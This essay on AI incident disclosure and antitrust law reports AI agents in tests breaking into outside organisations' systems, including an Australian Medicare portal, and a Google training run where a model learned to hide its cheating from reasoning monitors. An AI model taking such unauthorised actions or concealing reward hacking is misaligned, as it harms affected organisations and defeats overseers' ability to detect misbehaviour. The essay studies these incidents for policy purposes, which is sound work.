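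A confidential channel between rivals would probably not have helped in June, because OpenAI had not yet put together what its own staff had seen. The public disclosure in July did help. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says it prompted the company to start searching 141,006 of its own test runs two days later. Anthropic quickly found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

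Anthropic then paused some testing and training, added monitoring that can stop a test in real time, and asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that their test environments are sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack, and thanks OpenAI for publishing details that helped make them possible. This is unusually clear evidence that one developer's account of a failure made a rival more careful, because Anthropic says what prompted its review and the dates are consistent with that explanation.

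On 4 August, two outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, reported more cases of OpenAI and Anthropic models trying to compromise other organisations' systems, sometimes successfully (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

Reporting first exposed OpenAI to an unfavorable comparison as well as the California lawsuit. Anthropic's post listed several ways in which its own incidents were less serious than OpenAI's. The comparison was mostly fair, but any company deciding whether to report a failure can expect rivals to make a similar one. Amodei took a more useful approach in September, writing that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

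It is hard to say how voluntary OpenAI's disclosure was. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI might not have been able to hide its involvement for long. Anthropic had a better chance of keeping its incidents secret, but it reported them after a rival had already admitted something worse.

### What METR could investigate

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own investigation process and the earlier incidents during training. The report therefore explains much about why the agents attacked but little about why OpenAI missed the warnings, whereas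 an air-crash investigation would normally examine both.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the published report to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than a hundred. An incident report can therefore raise the same conflict as other disclosures of raw reasoning, between informing researchers and protecting information from rivals.

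METR also acknowledged that its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for investigators to have access and editorial independence like the NTSB's, imposed by law if necessary. METR had already proposed that companies log incidents systematically and open the worst to deeper, independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

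### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching healthcare costs got into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the government says the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI says these contained aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says the agent also wrote files to an internal server, but OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. Neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent reached personal records.

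OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after one of the company's models accessed a Medicare portal, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Prime Minister Albanese said this took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also complained to Sam Altman. The incident may have affected three other government systems, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026).

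The delay left Australian officials badly informed. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the risks that the Hugging Face attack had revealed. OpenAI had not yet told the government that an OpenAI agent had entered a government system the month before.

Outsiders often measure such delays from the day of the incident, which can make a slow discovery look like a slow warning:

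| Incident | When it happened | When the company told those affected | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April | 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | June | September | By 24 September |

Anthropic took at least 88 days after its earliest incident to notify those affected, so by this measure it was no faster than OpenAI was with Australia. But Anthropic sent the notices three days after it identified the incidents. To judge OpenAI fairly, we would need to know when it first understood what its agent had done. If OpenAI found out only when it searched old records after the Hugging Face attack, much of the delay was a failure of monitoring, but if it knew in June, it chose to wait. A reporting rule should therefore limit the time between discovery and notice,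 and separately require developers to look for incidents.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) refers to emails and texts that reveal "delays and worries in Canberra", so communication within the government may have been slow too. By November Australia was planning tougher AI rules in response, according to the same outlet's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. There is less evidence that the breach changed what other developers do, perhaps because they had already begun reviewing their tests in July.

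### Google's training mistake

Google reported a failure that harmed nobody. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examined a small training run in which Google had mistakenly penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. Developers generally avoid such penalties because the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. None of Google's production models came from this run.

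*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results in which words associated with cheating became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention it less.

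Google made this public on 13 October in its announcement, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The passage Cheng quotes doesn't give the date of the training run, so readers can't tell from it how long Google had known.

Other companies have also made this mistake. Anthropic exposed its Mythos Preview model's reasoning to the training signal in around 8 percent of training episodes, at least the second time it had made such an error, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI reported a similar error in training several models but found no clear damage. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

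Google's figures are useful to rivals because they show that the damage can be large under some conditions, even though OpenAI didn't detect any. But they come from one small run, and it is too early to tell whether they have changed anybody's training. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April to fix this and other faults, so it can't have been responding to Google. Google also gave up little by publishing, since the finding was only slightly embarrassing and there was no victim who could sue.

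### How sharing information can help competitors collude

Competitors that share information can draw scrutiny from competition authorities, because some exchanges help companies keep prices high. Suppose two concrete suppliers each earn 10 units a month as long as both charge a high price. A supplier that secretly offers discounts earns 15 a month until the other notices and starts a price war, which leaves each with 4 a month. If the other takes ten months to notice, the discounter gains 50 units before the price war begins. If the other notices after one month, the discounter gains only 5 and loses 6 in the first month of the price war. Discounting is much less tempting when rivals can see each other's prices.

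Something like this seems to have happened in Denmark. In 1993 the competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual companies actually charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions, expecting this to increase competition. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that average prices instead rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. They found little evidence that growing demand or a shortage of capacity explained the increase, and attributed it to publication making it easier for suppliers to avoid competing on price.

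The Danish case shows that information can restrain competition even when the companies never meet and the government publishes it with good intentions. It doesn't show that safety disclosure raises prices. AI developers already publish most of their list prices, and a report on a failed test doesn't reveal discounts.

An agreement to slow down AI development resembles a cartel in that both last longer if each member can see whether the others are cheating. Competition authorities usually worry about the same kind of monitoring that would make a slowdown credible.

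### Vulnerabilities, release dates and slowdowns

US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and people harmed by one can sue for three times their losses. EU law prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit production or technical development. Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to cooperation on AI safety, so the outcomes described below are only likely.

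| What developers do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Privately share planned release dates | Risky, and could be evidence of an agreement to delay | Probably unlawful if it reveals future strategy |
| Agree to slow down | Probably unlawful without legislation | Probably unlawful unless the companies can justify an exemption |

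A warning that a type of safeguard is easy to bypass helps rivals protect their users and has little to do with prices or output. In 2014 the US competition agencies said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Companies could still face such problems if they included their product plans with the warning.

A rival that knows a company's release date knows how long it can wait before launching its own model. A company can announce the date publicly for its customers' benefit, but a private exchange removes the uncertainty that makes rivals hurry. Even one meeting at which competitors reveal their intentions can violate EU law. Safety staff may sometimes need to say when a test will end, so they should be careful about what else that reveals.

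An agreement to slow down restricts output directly, and good intentions may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. EU law allows an exemption if an agreement brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. Developers might argue that avoiding a catastrophe meets these conditions, but they would have to prove it.

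This strictness makes sense because safety talks can turn into an agreement to do less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had used technical meetings to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhausts. The companies had the technology to do better than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree on a weak common standard and present it as cooperation on safety.

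A company remains free to slow down by itself, and developers can ask a legislature to impose a slowdown on all of them. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, which seems right.

### Existing agreements and proposals for legal protection

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances particular to frontier AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the members at the time as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that the Forum has published very few details about how the sharing works. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the members share or whether the agreement has prevented any failures. Of the three kinds of information, capability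 advances are the most likely to help a competitor, so the rules for sharing them matter most.

Companies can also test each other's models directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. Felstead discusses this as one of several forms of cooperation. Such testing can uncover faults that a company has overlooked, but it also gives a rival's staff a close look at the product.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The Call sets no deadlines, so a company could wait as long as OpenAI did with Australia without clearly breaking its promise. Google and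 Meta do belong to the Forum, but Chinese developers belong to neither.

Felstead proposes that the US government protect cooperation on safety through legislation, official guidance or both. He argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may discourage companies from cooperating, even if they would win. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024, the same year the US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. However, companies can also use antitrust as an excuse for not sharing, and the disclosures of July 2026 show how much they can tell each other by publishing. Clearer rules would help most with sharing details that are too dangerous to publish.

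Two US laws offer models. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies antitrust protection when they exchanged information about cyber threats, though Congress set an expiry date. Another law limits the damages that registered joint research ventures can face. A similar protection for AI could cover incidents, vulnerabilities and test methods, but exclude prices, release dates and any agreement about how fast to develop models. It could also adopt aviation's deadline and protect developers only if they report a failure within ten days of discovering it and have already told the affected organisations.
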